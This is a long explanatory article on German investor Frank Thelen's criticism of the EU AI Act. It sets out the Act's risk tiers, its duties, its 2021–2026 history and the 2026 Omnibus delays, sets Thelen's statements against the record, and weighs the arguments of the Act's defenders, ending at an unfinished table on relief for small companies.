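# Frank Thelen's criticism of the EU AI Act as a brake on European innovation

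## Who Frank Thelen is and what the AI Act requires

Frank Thelen is a German technology investor and television personality who argues that European regulation burdens young companies and leaves the development of artificial intelligence to the United States and China. One law he criticizes is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems and models in the European Union according to the risk they pose. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed its heaviest duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

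Thelen founded his first software company in 1994 and later co-founded ip.labs, an online photo service that Fujifilm bought in 2008. He heads Freigeist Capital, an early-stage venture capital firm whose investments include the business software maker Xentral and the satellite company EnduroSat. He is best known in Germany for "Die Höhle der Löwen" ("The Lions' Den"), the German version of "Shark Tank", in which founders pitch to a panel of investors. He sat on the panel from 2014 to 2020 and returned as a regular in 2025.

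In his bestselling book *10xDNA* (2020), he argues that German and European companies will fall behind American and Chinese ones unless they adopt a "10x mindset". From 2018 to 2021 he co-led the German government's Innovation Council on digitalisation with Dorothee Bär, then minister of state for digital affairs. His own company, Frank Thelen Media, says he has about a million online followers, roughly half of them on LinkedIn. He also has money in the field through Freigeist and TEQ Capital, a fund company he founded.

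### Four levels of risk

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. A language model that answers a shop's customers falls under different rules from the same model in a hiring tool, because mistakes in the two uses harm people in very different ways. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk.

The top tier consists of outright bans, of which there have been nine since the 2026 amendment. One covers social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it without good reason. Others cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

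The Act allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software for recruiters and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside check before the product is sold. A provider whose Annex III system poses no significant risk need not treat it as high-risk, but must document its assessment and register the system.

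The next level down carries only transparency duties. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine, and they must label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated.

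All other AI systems, such as spam filters, can be sold without meeting new product requirements. The Commission believes most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Their providers and business users have only one general duty, AI literacy, which means that staff should understand the systems they work with.

### What a high-risk provider has to do

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it at work. Most of the burden falls on the provider, such as a startup that sells CV-sorting software to employers.

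While it builds the product, the startup must continuously identify and reduce risks. Its training and test data must be relevant and representative, so for a hiring tool it must check, for example, whether past hiring decisions have biased the data against women or older applicants. It must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies. The system must record logs automatically, and these must be kept for at least six months, according to *Obligations on providers*, an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The startup must also give the employer instructions, design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

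Other duties concern the company and the sale, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* reproduces the full list. The startup needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and complaints. Before the sale, it carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the system. It must correct any fault it finds later and inform those concerned. It must also meet accessibility rules and prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

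The CV-sorting startup does the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as remote face recognition can require assessment by an outside body. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in the safety law that covers them, which often involves such a body.

The employer who buys the software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that the system plays a part in the decision. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7 percent for breaching the bans. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. How much compliance costs a small company is disputed.

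### Duties for general-purpose models

Large language models have their own chapter, because a developer cannot foresee every use that others will make of them. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the amended text, sets four duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
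- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must also notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These risks include help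 with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

This chapter mostly benefits the typical European startup. A company that builds an application on a model from OpenAI or Mistral does not become a model provider by doing so, and it gains a right to documentation from the model's provider.

### Companies outside the EU

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company in California or Shenzhen that sells a hiring tool in Germany has the same duties as a competitor in Berlin. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers who sell nothing in the EU, if someone uses their system's output there.

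The large American companies have adapted to the Act's requirements. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data and that Anthropic plans a tool for detecting its watermarks. Google and Meta said in July 2026 that they would adopt transparency and watermarking tools.

Although the duties are the same for both, an American startup can grow at home first and deal with the Act when it expands to Europe, whereas a German one has to deal with it in its first market. The Act exempts systems and models that serve only scientific research, and it does not cover development work before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. It does not limit the size of the models that European laboratories may train.

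### From proposal to law, 2021 to 2024

Most regulators have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha presents the EU's choice of binding rules as a departure from that pattern. The EU took a little over three years to adopt them.

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the proposal was still before Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, negotiators added the chapter on such models during the negotiations. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, including duties for "foundation models", then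 the term for large models that serve many purposes. The trilogue, the final negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, began the same day.

The Act nearly failed over those models. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish a standard description of each model and initially face no sanctions. The three governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany each had a young company developing such models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on voluntary commitments for the most powerful models. During these negotiations, the governments of the EU's three largest economies thus shared investors' fear that the Act would hold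 back European developers.

The negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties but split them into two tiers, with documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models and risk management only for the most powerful. They also kept codes of practice as a way of showing compliance. Germany, France and Italy accepted the compromise when the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously in February 2024. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

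### The AI Omnibus and the law in late 2026

When the AI Act entered into force, most of its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending package, the AI Omnibus. Parliament and Council failed to agree on it in April 2026 but reached a deal in early May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), and the Council voted on 29 June. The new law changed the timetable and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the duties would have applied.

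Lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Technical standards, national authorities and conformity assessment bodies were late, which resulted in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Critics of the Act can fairly cite that sentence, though lawmakers attributed the extra burden to poor preparation and left the high-risk requirements largely unchanged. They found the AI literacy duty itself too onerous, particularly for smaller enterprises. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

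The package also narrows the definition of a safety component, so software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient stays out of the high-risk category. It removes machinery, which is important to German industry, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some changes tighten the law. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, wider powers over AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying model.

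The table combines the current dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with those in the original Act.

| Applies from | What applies | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
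| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test scheme) open to each member state's companies | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
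| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, though general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties, which make up most of what a startup would have to do, do not yet bind anyone. The Omnibus delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III and by twelve for Annex I. So far, they can only have affected European companies in anticipation, by leading them to spend money on preparing or hold back products, or by deterring investors.

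A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its compliance date is also exempt from the new duties until the provider significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Preparing is still difficult because the standards are incomplete. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for a set on high-risk systems in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. The CV-sorting startup can therefore set up its procedures with some confidence, but for data quality, human oversight and accuracy it has the text of the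 Act and no finished standard.

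## What Thelen has said, and when

Thelen has criticised European regulation for years, mostly in general terms or over laws other than the AI Act. During the pandemic he attacked the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and in 2026 he told a congress in Zurich that Europe was regulating itself "to death". No quoted statement has surfaced in which he names the AI Act, so his criticism applies to it only as one of the many rules he objects to.

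### The attack on the GDPR

Thelen probably made his earliest statement on the subject in an interview with the customer magazine of ELO, a German maker of document management software. The interview, *We desperately need a new mindset*, is undated, but Thelen speaks of the pandemic as a current crisis and mentions his book *10xDNA*, so it took place in 2020 at the earliest, possibly before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

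When the interviewer asked whether the EU's concern for data privacy stifles innovation, Thelen answered, "Definitely". He expects data to become the most valuable asset because self-driving cars, faster drug development and earlier diagnoses all depend on it. In his view, privacy law gives American and Chinese companies an advantage by keeping European companies from using data.

He also blamed German managers, who he said concentrate on avoiding mistakes and collecting the next annual bonus. He said that public health departments still worked on paper and that some digital projects failed because the people running them lacked the skills. He asked for "a more agile legal system" that would quickly pass the rules new technologies need, rather than simply for less law. He cited France as a model for its willingness to invest in startups. France applies the same GDPR as Germany, so the privacy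 law cannot explain the difference he admired.

Thelen was wrong to say that "the big players from the USA are exempt" from the GDPR, which he said makes it almost impossible for German companies to use data. Article 3 of the GDPR covers any company that processes personal data in connection with an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. Google and Meta both run their European business from Dublin. The article also covers companies with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitor what people do there. The French regulator fined Google €50 million under the GDPR in January 2019, before Thelen gave the interview, and the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

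Thelen could have made a narrower claim that holds up, which is that American companies have real advantages under the GDPR but no exemption from it. The GDPR does not apply to an American company that handles the data of American customers at home, whereas a German company must follow it for all its customers, including foreign ones. American companies can therefore develop a product on domestic data first. The largest ones can also pay for big legal departments.

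### 2023 and 2024

Thelen's record is thinnest for the two years in which the EU negotiated and passed the AI Act. In May 2023 he spoke at OMR, a digital marketing conference in Hamburg. In *Frank Thelen at OMR in Hamburg on the future of technology*, written for a speakers' agency, Weinand (2023) reported that Thelen called for investment in education and research and for better conditions for technology companies. Thelen also told the audience that they would lose their jobs to people who can handle AI, not to AI itself. Weinand's account does not mention the Act, although Parliament was a month away from adopting its position on it.

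Two months later he was a guest on The Most Awesome Founder Podcast, from the German business school WHU. The notes for the episode, *The impact of AI on Startups, VC and Society with Frank Thelen* (2023), list the questions with their times. Starting at 27:40, the hosts asked for his opinion on how AI regulation in the EU was moving, whether he saw regulatory risks, and how to deal with disagreements over data rules. These topics took up almost nine minutes of the 47-minute episode, so he very probably gave a view on the draft Act, but the notes do not record it. His remarks from 2025 and 2026 cannot show what it was, because the draft under discussion in July 2023 differed from the law that the EU later passed and amended.

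Thelen also discussed Europe's position when regulation was not the topic, in an interview with the American fund company ARK Invest for For Your Innovation's *Disruptive Innovation in Europe with Frank Thelen*. The episode is undated, but it introduces him as the founder of 10xDNA, whose funds started in 2021 according to Digital X's *Frank Thelen*, so it almost certainly dates from that year or later. According to the summary, Europe is held back by a lack of late-stage funding, the large sums that a proven startup needs to grow, and German caution slows the adoption of financial technology. The summary also says that Europe could lead in robotics and biotechnology because it is good at manufacturing. Its key points do not include regulation.

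### From November 2025 onwards

On 20 November 2025, the day after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a German trade website published Thelen's commentary *Nullwachstum trotz KI-Boom* ("Zero growth despite the AI boom"). Thelen (2025) did not mention the Omnibus. He compared Germany's expected growth of 0.2 percent with the $600 billion that Meta plans to invest in the United States over three years.

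His explanation is mainly about data centres, which he described as huge machines that turn electricity into computing power. He said companies build them where energy is cheap and the authorities decide within months. He argued that Germany has high energy prices, "dense" rules and long procedures, and risks becoming a country that only uses AI and no longer develops it. These are mostly complaints about energy policy and permits, and the AI Act does not affect how long it takes to get a data centre approved. Thelen also listed "clear regulation" among the things companies need, again asking for better rules rather than none.

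In February 2026 he appeared on the German podcast "ungeskriptet". His website's summary, *Podcast „ungeskriptet": KI übernimmt schneller, als wir bereit sind* (2026), reports his view that AI could already do a large part of traditional office work and that humanoid robots are ready for mass production. The conversation also covered the race with China and the existential risks of AI. The summary does not mention regulation.

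Thelen used his sharpest words on the subject in his Zurich speech. *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* (2026) ("The next five years will be crazier than we think"), a summary on his website of a report by the Austrian outlet News.at, dated 27 April 2026, reports him saying that Europe regulates itself "to death" and thinks too small, while China and the United States press ahead with concrete plans. He argued that less regulation would massively change the playing field for European companies, but he named no law. He also said that rare earths, energy and chips would decide the economic contest. AI rules have little influence on any of these.

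In a 2026 LinkedIn post, reproduced on the *Newsroom* page of his website, Thelen argues that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had mainly financial reasons for warning of losing control over AI and calling for a slowdown. According to Thelen, OpenAI is preparing to go public and wants to cut back on extremely expensive training runs, and "we need to slow down" sounds better than "we need to save money". He may be right about Altman's motives, but the warning could still be true. The post matters for the AI Act because loss of control is one of the risks that providers of the most powerful models must assess under it. Someone who sees such warnings as financial tactics will see less point in that duty, though Thelen does not draw this conclusion himself.

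The table sets his statements beside the progress of the Act.

| Date | Occasion | What he talked about | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or later | ELO interview | GDPR, paper-based government, managers' fear of mistakes | Not yet proposed, or under negotiation |
| 2021 or later | For Your Innovation podcast | Late-stage funding, German caution | Uncertain |
| May 2023 | OMR talk in Hamburg | Conditions for technology companies | Parliament preparing its position |
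| 19 July 2023 | The Most Awesome Founder Podcast | EU regulation of AI, in reply to questions | Trilogue |
| 20 November 2025 | Commentary on a trade website | Energy prices, permits, bureaucracy | In force; AI Omnibus one day old |
| 7 February 2026 | "ungeskriptet" podcast | Pace of AI, race with China | AI Omnibus under negotiation |
| 27 April 2026 (report) | Congress in Zurich | European regulation in general | AI Omnibus under negotiation |
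| 2026 | LinkedIn post | OpenAI's reasons for a slowdown | Act in force |

### The argument step by step

Thelen's overall argument is that rules take up companies' money and time, which hurts small companies most. In his view, founders and investors therefore go elsewhere, and Europe ends up buying its AI from others.

Besides paying lawyers, a startup that sells CV-sorting software has to spend working hours on documentation and testing instead of on the product. It may also drop a feature because nobody in the company can tell whether the law allows it. Thelen similarly worries that the GDPR stops companies from building products by keeping them from using the data.

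Small companies suffer more because much of the work is the same at any size. A startup writes the same kind of technical documentation as a corporation with a similar product, but has fewer customers to spread the cost over. It also depends on investors' money, which may run out while it waits for an authority to answer. Thelen himself usually contrasts European companies with American ones, rather than small companies with large ones. A small American company that sells in Germany may struggle with the AI Act while a large German one copes easily.

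Thelen's clearest statement on departures is his November 2025 commentary. He wrote that the winners will emerge in countries with cheap energy, quick permits and clear rules, and that German investors may miss out on the business. The *News* page of his website links to reports that Scanbot SDK, a Bonn software company in his portfolio, was sold to the American firm Apryse for just under €100 million. But early-stage investors normally make their money by selling, often to foreign buyers, and the reports summarised there describe a successful exit rather than an attempt to escape regulation.

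If development moves elsewhere, Europe can still use AI, but as a customer. Thelen expects this to affect wages. He argues that AI raises output per hour of work, and that a country with limited or expensive access to computing power will gain less from it. Other countries will then set the technical standards, and Germany will import them.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that rules cause departures, because Thelen has also blamed cautious managers, scarce late-stage funding, expensive electricity, slow permits and paper files. If those account for most of Europe's lag, a lighter AI Act would change little. To show that the Act matters, he would have to say how much of Europe's lag comes from regulation and how much of that share comes from this law, which he has not tried to do in any of these statements.

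### Critics who name the AI Act

Others have made the same case in more detail and about the Act itself. On 30 June 2023, two weeks after the trilogue began, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus published an open letter against Parliament's version. They objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily, regardless of how they were used, and would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks on companies that develop or use them. They warned that innovative companies would then move abroad, investors would withdraw their money, and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. The executives wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could adapt them as the technology changed.

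The letter applies Thelen's argument to a specific text, so the argument can be checked. The final Act met part of the objection by requiring risk management only for the most powerful general-purpose models. Most of the signatories were large companies with their own interests, so the letter is better evidence that industry disliked the draft than that startups could not have operated under it.

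The trade association DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies in Brussels, warned in a joint statement that the EU risked regulating young AI companies out of existence, as reported in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. The German AI association, KI Verband, published a survey of 113 AI startups in the EU and a group of venture capital investors, in which 73 percent of the investors expected the draft Act to reduce or significantly reduce the startups' competitiveness. The association also argued, as Thelen does not, that a burden on startups slows down their customers, because apart from foreign technology giants and a few local companies, only startups bring AI to ordinary businesses. However, the survey measured expectations about a draft, and the investors had money at stake.

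The most careful version of this criticism comes from a group without such a stake, the economists and legal scholars on the German economics ministry's scientific advisory board. In a 2024 letter about the newly negotiated Act, the board took seriously the risk that Europe's already very small share of the AI market would shrink further and that no innovative new products would emerge there. It called legal certainty the Act's most important contribution to innovation and asked for official guidelines soon, but did not ask the government to fight the Act.

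The board expected trouble because an AI company in Germany has to follow the AI Act alongside the GDPR, the Data Act and other laws, each with its own authority. It proposed a single procedure, like the one German administrative law already provides for some large projects. The CV-sorting startup would then apply to one authority, which could check its plans in advance and issue one binding approval under all the laws.

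The board also worried about open-source AI, which it considered the most realistic route for European companies, especially if they refine existing models for a particular field. The Act exempts open-source systems from some duties, but not when they are high-risk, and the board found the high-risk list broad and the rules for general-purpose models unclear. It expected only limited help from the research exemption, which does not cover real-world tests. Like Thelen, the board also blamed underdeveloped infrastructure for part of Europe's lag, and it asked for fast internet, data centres and usable data.

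The Commission has to evaluate the Act. To find out whether the fears were justified, the board wanted it to collect solid data from the start, above all on the market share of European providers. The board wrote that a further fall would be alarming. The Act would not necessarily be the cause, since the share could also drop because American companies invest more.

Thelen's habit of attacking regulation as a whole gets some support from a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examined how the Act fits with the GDPR, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. They found each law well targeted on its own, but concluded that the laws together create significant complexity. A founder has to deal with all of them at once and may not care which one caused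 a delay, but the distinction matters a great deal to lawmakers because relaxing the AI Act won't fix a problem that comes from the GDPR.

By 2025 such criticism had reached the German government. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the parties negotiating a coalition wanted to make the Act more "innovation-friendly", and that German AI startups supported them. Thelen's general view is also close to that of Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary in the digital ministry, who warned in September 2026 that Europe concentrates too much on regulation and is losing touch with the United States and China in AI development, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). Jarzombek also called on companies to invest more in AI data centres.

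### His financial interest

Thelen earns money from the kind of companies he defends. Freigeist has invested in startups such as RobCo, which builds factory robots, and lighter rules could make such companies cheaper to run and easier to sell. It is less clear how much the AI Act itself affects his wealth. The four television investments he has named as his most successful, yfood, Ankerkraut, 3Bears and Little Lunch, all sell food.

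He also runs TEQ Capital, which manages more than €100 million in funds that hold listed companies. In the winter of 2025–26 it launched an exchange-traded fund for private investors, the TEQ – General Artificial Intelligence ETF. The fund holds about 90 companies across the whole AI value chain, and Thelen provided €1 million of his own money as seed funding. The magazine Capital later reported that the fund had gained about 34 percent since its launch, more than twice as much as the MSCI World, a global share index.

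This second interest differs from the first because a fund that invests along the whole AI value chain can do well even if Europe falls behind, as long as spending on AI continues somewhere. Thelen wrote in November 2025 that the boom would come with or without Germany, and he advised investors to look at the suppliers behind it, such as makers of chips, special machines and cooling technology. In the same commentary, which he signed as head of TEQ Capital, he both criticized German policy and made a case for his line of business.

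None of this makes his argument wrong, and the same standard applies to Altman, whose warnings Thelen explained by OpenAI's finances. An investor who sits in on startups' budget meetings may know more than most people about compliance costs. But Thelen's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, and he is well placed to supply it. He could name a company in his portfolio that delayed a product, moved abroad or lost an investor because of the AI Act, though his recorded statements contain no such case.

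## The case made by the Act's defenders

No published reply to Thelen by name has surfaced. He came close to a debate in May 2025, when he and Sascha Lobo, a German writer on digital technology, took questions from an AI system on stage at OMR in Hamburg. Lobo announced a podcast on digital sovereignty and Europe's role in AI, but Weinand (2025), in *Sascha Lobo & Frank Thelen in the AI talk*, reports no exchange about the AI Act. The Act's defenders were answering trade associations, American officials and technology companies, who share Thelen's view that European rules hold European companies back.

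Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, made the boldest claim for the Act on 8 December 2023, the night of the political agreement. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), he called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" in "the global race for trustworthy AI". In a post on X, which Silicon Republic reproduced, he omitted "trustworthy" and wrote of leading "the global AI race". These ambitions differ, since Europe could lead in trustworthy AI and still be far behind in AI as a whole.

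At least one founder, Jim Dowling of the AI company Hopsworks, shared those hopes. He wrote that month that the Act could make access to capital less decisive in the AI business (Dowling, in *EU's landmark AI Act is Europe's one chance*). That would greatly help Europe, where Thelen and others count scarce funding among the main handicaps. But investment plans like Meta's $600 billion suggest that capital matters as much as ever.

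### Most products get few new duties

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, usually begins her defence of the Act by saying that its strict rules cover little of the market. "Most AI systems pose low or no risk," she said in February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored": Senior EU Official On AI*. She wants strict standards and tests before sale only for systems whose decisions deeply affect people's lives.

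Some founders expect the Act to have little effect on their own companies. Monika Wyszyńska co-founded SmartyMeet, a Polish app that takes notes and translates in online meetings. In March 2023, when the law was still a draft, she expected to have to tell customers that they were dealing with a chatbot and called this "the only impact on us", according to *'They'll all go to the US'* (Wanat, 2023), an article on the startup news site Sifted. The final Act requires slightly more, because providers of text-generating systems must also mark the output. That is still far less than it requires of high-risk companies, such as a startup that sorts CVs, and Wyszyńska herself expected "a lot of bureaucracy" for such companies.

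The AI Act lets companies sell most AI products without asking anyone for permission. This argument works well against the harshest critics, such as Elon Musk, who told a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in September 2026 that in the EU "things are generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026).

But a founder has to know which level of risk applies. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk systems, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the parliamentary group that oversees enforcement, called the delay "entirely unacceptable". Without such guidance, a company whose system is close to the high-risk category may have to pay a lawyer to learn that it has almost no duties.

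### One law instead of up to 27

The Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The EU could have chosen a directive, which each state writes into its own law, often with differences. Virkkunen used this distinction in April 2025 to defend the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. She told a committee of Parliament that the directive would not have produced uniform rules (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*).

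Without the AI Act, a startup that sells CV-sorting software might have to comply with different laws on hiring software in Germany, France and Poland, and get a new legal review each time it enters a market. The EU's 27 member states could each have passed such a law, though nobody knows how many would have.

In 2026 the Act's defenders made this argument by comparing Europe with the United States. In the newsletter's paraphrase, Virkkunen argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that one EU law is better than a hundred American ones. She also told Reuters there that Europe offers investors long-term certainty and the rule of law, as Dastin reported. In April Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, said, "We have one AI Act for 450 million people," and contrasted this with the different rules in different American states. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's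 AI playbook* (2026), he was "flattered" that SB 53, a Californian AI law, resembles the European one.

At the G20 summit in September, Virkkunen responded to the American government's newly launched Carolina Principles, which urge other countries not to create new AI rules or regulators. She said the European and American systems differ little in practice, because Americans get similar protection through court cases and hundreds of state rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

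She has a good point about the state rules, which an American startup also has to follow. The court cases are a weaker comparison. Stan's example is an August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. Meta conceded this long after it became one of the world's largest companies, whereas a German startup with a high-risk product will have to do its paperwork before its first sale.

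Even industry critics of the Act value legal certainty. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI association that published the survey of worried investors, said Parliament's version reflected an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. Seven months later, when the German government was hesitating to approve the final text, KI Bundesverband (2024) still disliked parts of it, especially the definition of AI, but warned that rejecting it might do more damage. With European elections and a new Commission ahead, ordinary businesses could have spent months not knowing which rules would apply to the AI products they wanted to introduce. This argument supports finishing the law but doesn't show that the EU was right to start it. The European AI Forum, an umbrella group, was more positive. Its *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023) praised the agreement as a step towards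 legal certainty and a common framework.

Although the Act is a single law, the 27 member states can still apply it in different ways, because national authorities enforce most of it. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned that the Act could repeat the GDPR's problems with inconsistent enforcement. One country might put its data protection agency in charge and another its product safety regulator, and the two could judge the same hiring tool differently.

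### Trust as a reason to buy

Herman Kienhuis, managing partner of the Dutch venture capital firm Curiosity, is Thelen's closest counterpart among the defenders, because he also invests in young technology companies. He told Wanat in March 2023 that over-regulation is always a risk, but that the law would strengthen trust in AI and "improve adoption in the market". He expected founders to get used to it as they had to the GDPR, with the help of new compliance tools and shared experience. He added that founders who do not want to build AI in line with European values should perhaps "move somewhere else".

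An employer considering CV-sorting software can't easily check whether it discriminates against older applicants. If it does, the employer faces angry applicants and possibly a lawsuit. A CE mark and a signed declaration show that the provider has tested for such faults and is legally responsible for the tests. Cautious customers may then buy sooner, and a startup that sells the software may earn back what it spent on compliance. Virkkunen made the same case to NDTV: "For innovation to succeed, people must trust these technologies."

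Nicole Büttner, a board member of the Berlin AI investor Merantix, argued in Tech.eu's *The missed opportunity of the EU AI Act* that the Act's risk levels should free up investment, since investors now know which level an application falls under. She also thought "made in Europe" could come to stand for high quality. But she warned that the bureaucracy would be much harder for startups than for large companies, and said that a startup needing five compliance people among its first ten employees sends the wrong signal.

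Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, has confirmed that trust was the central idea. He told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the dominant view at the time was that people are more likely to adopt trustworthy AI. The possibility that companies might leave Europe because of the law, which is Thelen's main worry, came up only "in passing".

Mazzini calls the theory compelling and says it "might prove true". Nobody can confirm it yet for high-risk systems, because the rules for those systems do not yet apply and hardly any product carries a compliance mark that customers could reward. Like Thelen, Kienhuis has an interest in the outcome, because his firm backs founders of "responsible AI software companies", which would gain if the law steered customers towards them.

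### The heaviest model duties fall on giants

In May 2025 Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi responded to companies that wanted the EU to cut its AI rules for the sake of innovation. *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025) called the companies' claim "a red herring". Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Tamkivi is a partner at the European venture capital fund Plural and a former Skype executive.

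They estimate that about ten companies worldwide build models powerful enough to fall under the Act's safety and security requirements. These include Google and Meta, which can easily afford outside testing of their models. Leading developers also made safety commitments at summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, so according to the article they cannot now call such tests unworkable. The article compares the tests with clinical trials for new medicines and cites a survey in which between 62 and 87 percent of experts agreed that outside assessments reduce systemic risks. However, Uuk's own institute was one of the four organisations behind the survey.

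Uuk and Tamkivi agree with Thelen that bureaucracy holds back European startups, but they blame different rules, which would remain even if the EU stopped testing Google's models. In Estonia, their home country, a founder can set up a company online in ten minutes for about €200. In Belgium the notary alone costs more than €1,000, the bank wants to meet the founder in person, and the process can take weeks. In Greece or Italy it can take months. A startup that expands across a border then faces new national requirements for hiring, raising money and serving customers.

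This is a strong reply to anyone who says that the safety rules for the largest models crush small European companies. It doesn't apply to the CV-sorting startup, whose duties come from the high-risk chapter, which the article hardly discusses. The lighter duties for general-purpose models also apply to far more than ten companies. On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright, according to Stan. If a European developer such as Mistral wants to catch up with the Americans, it takes on the heaviest duties as soon as it trains a model above the threshold.

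### Relief for small companies

Defenders also point out that lawmakers wrote special provisions for small companies into the Act.

| Relief | Where in the Act | What a small company gets |
|---|---|---|
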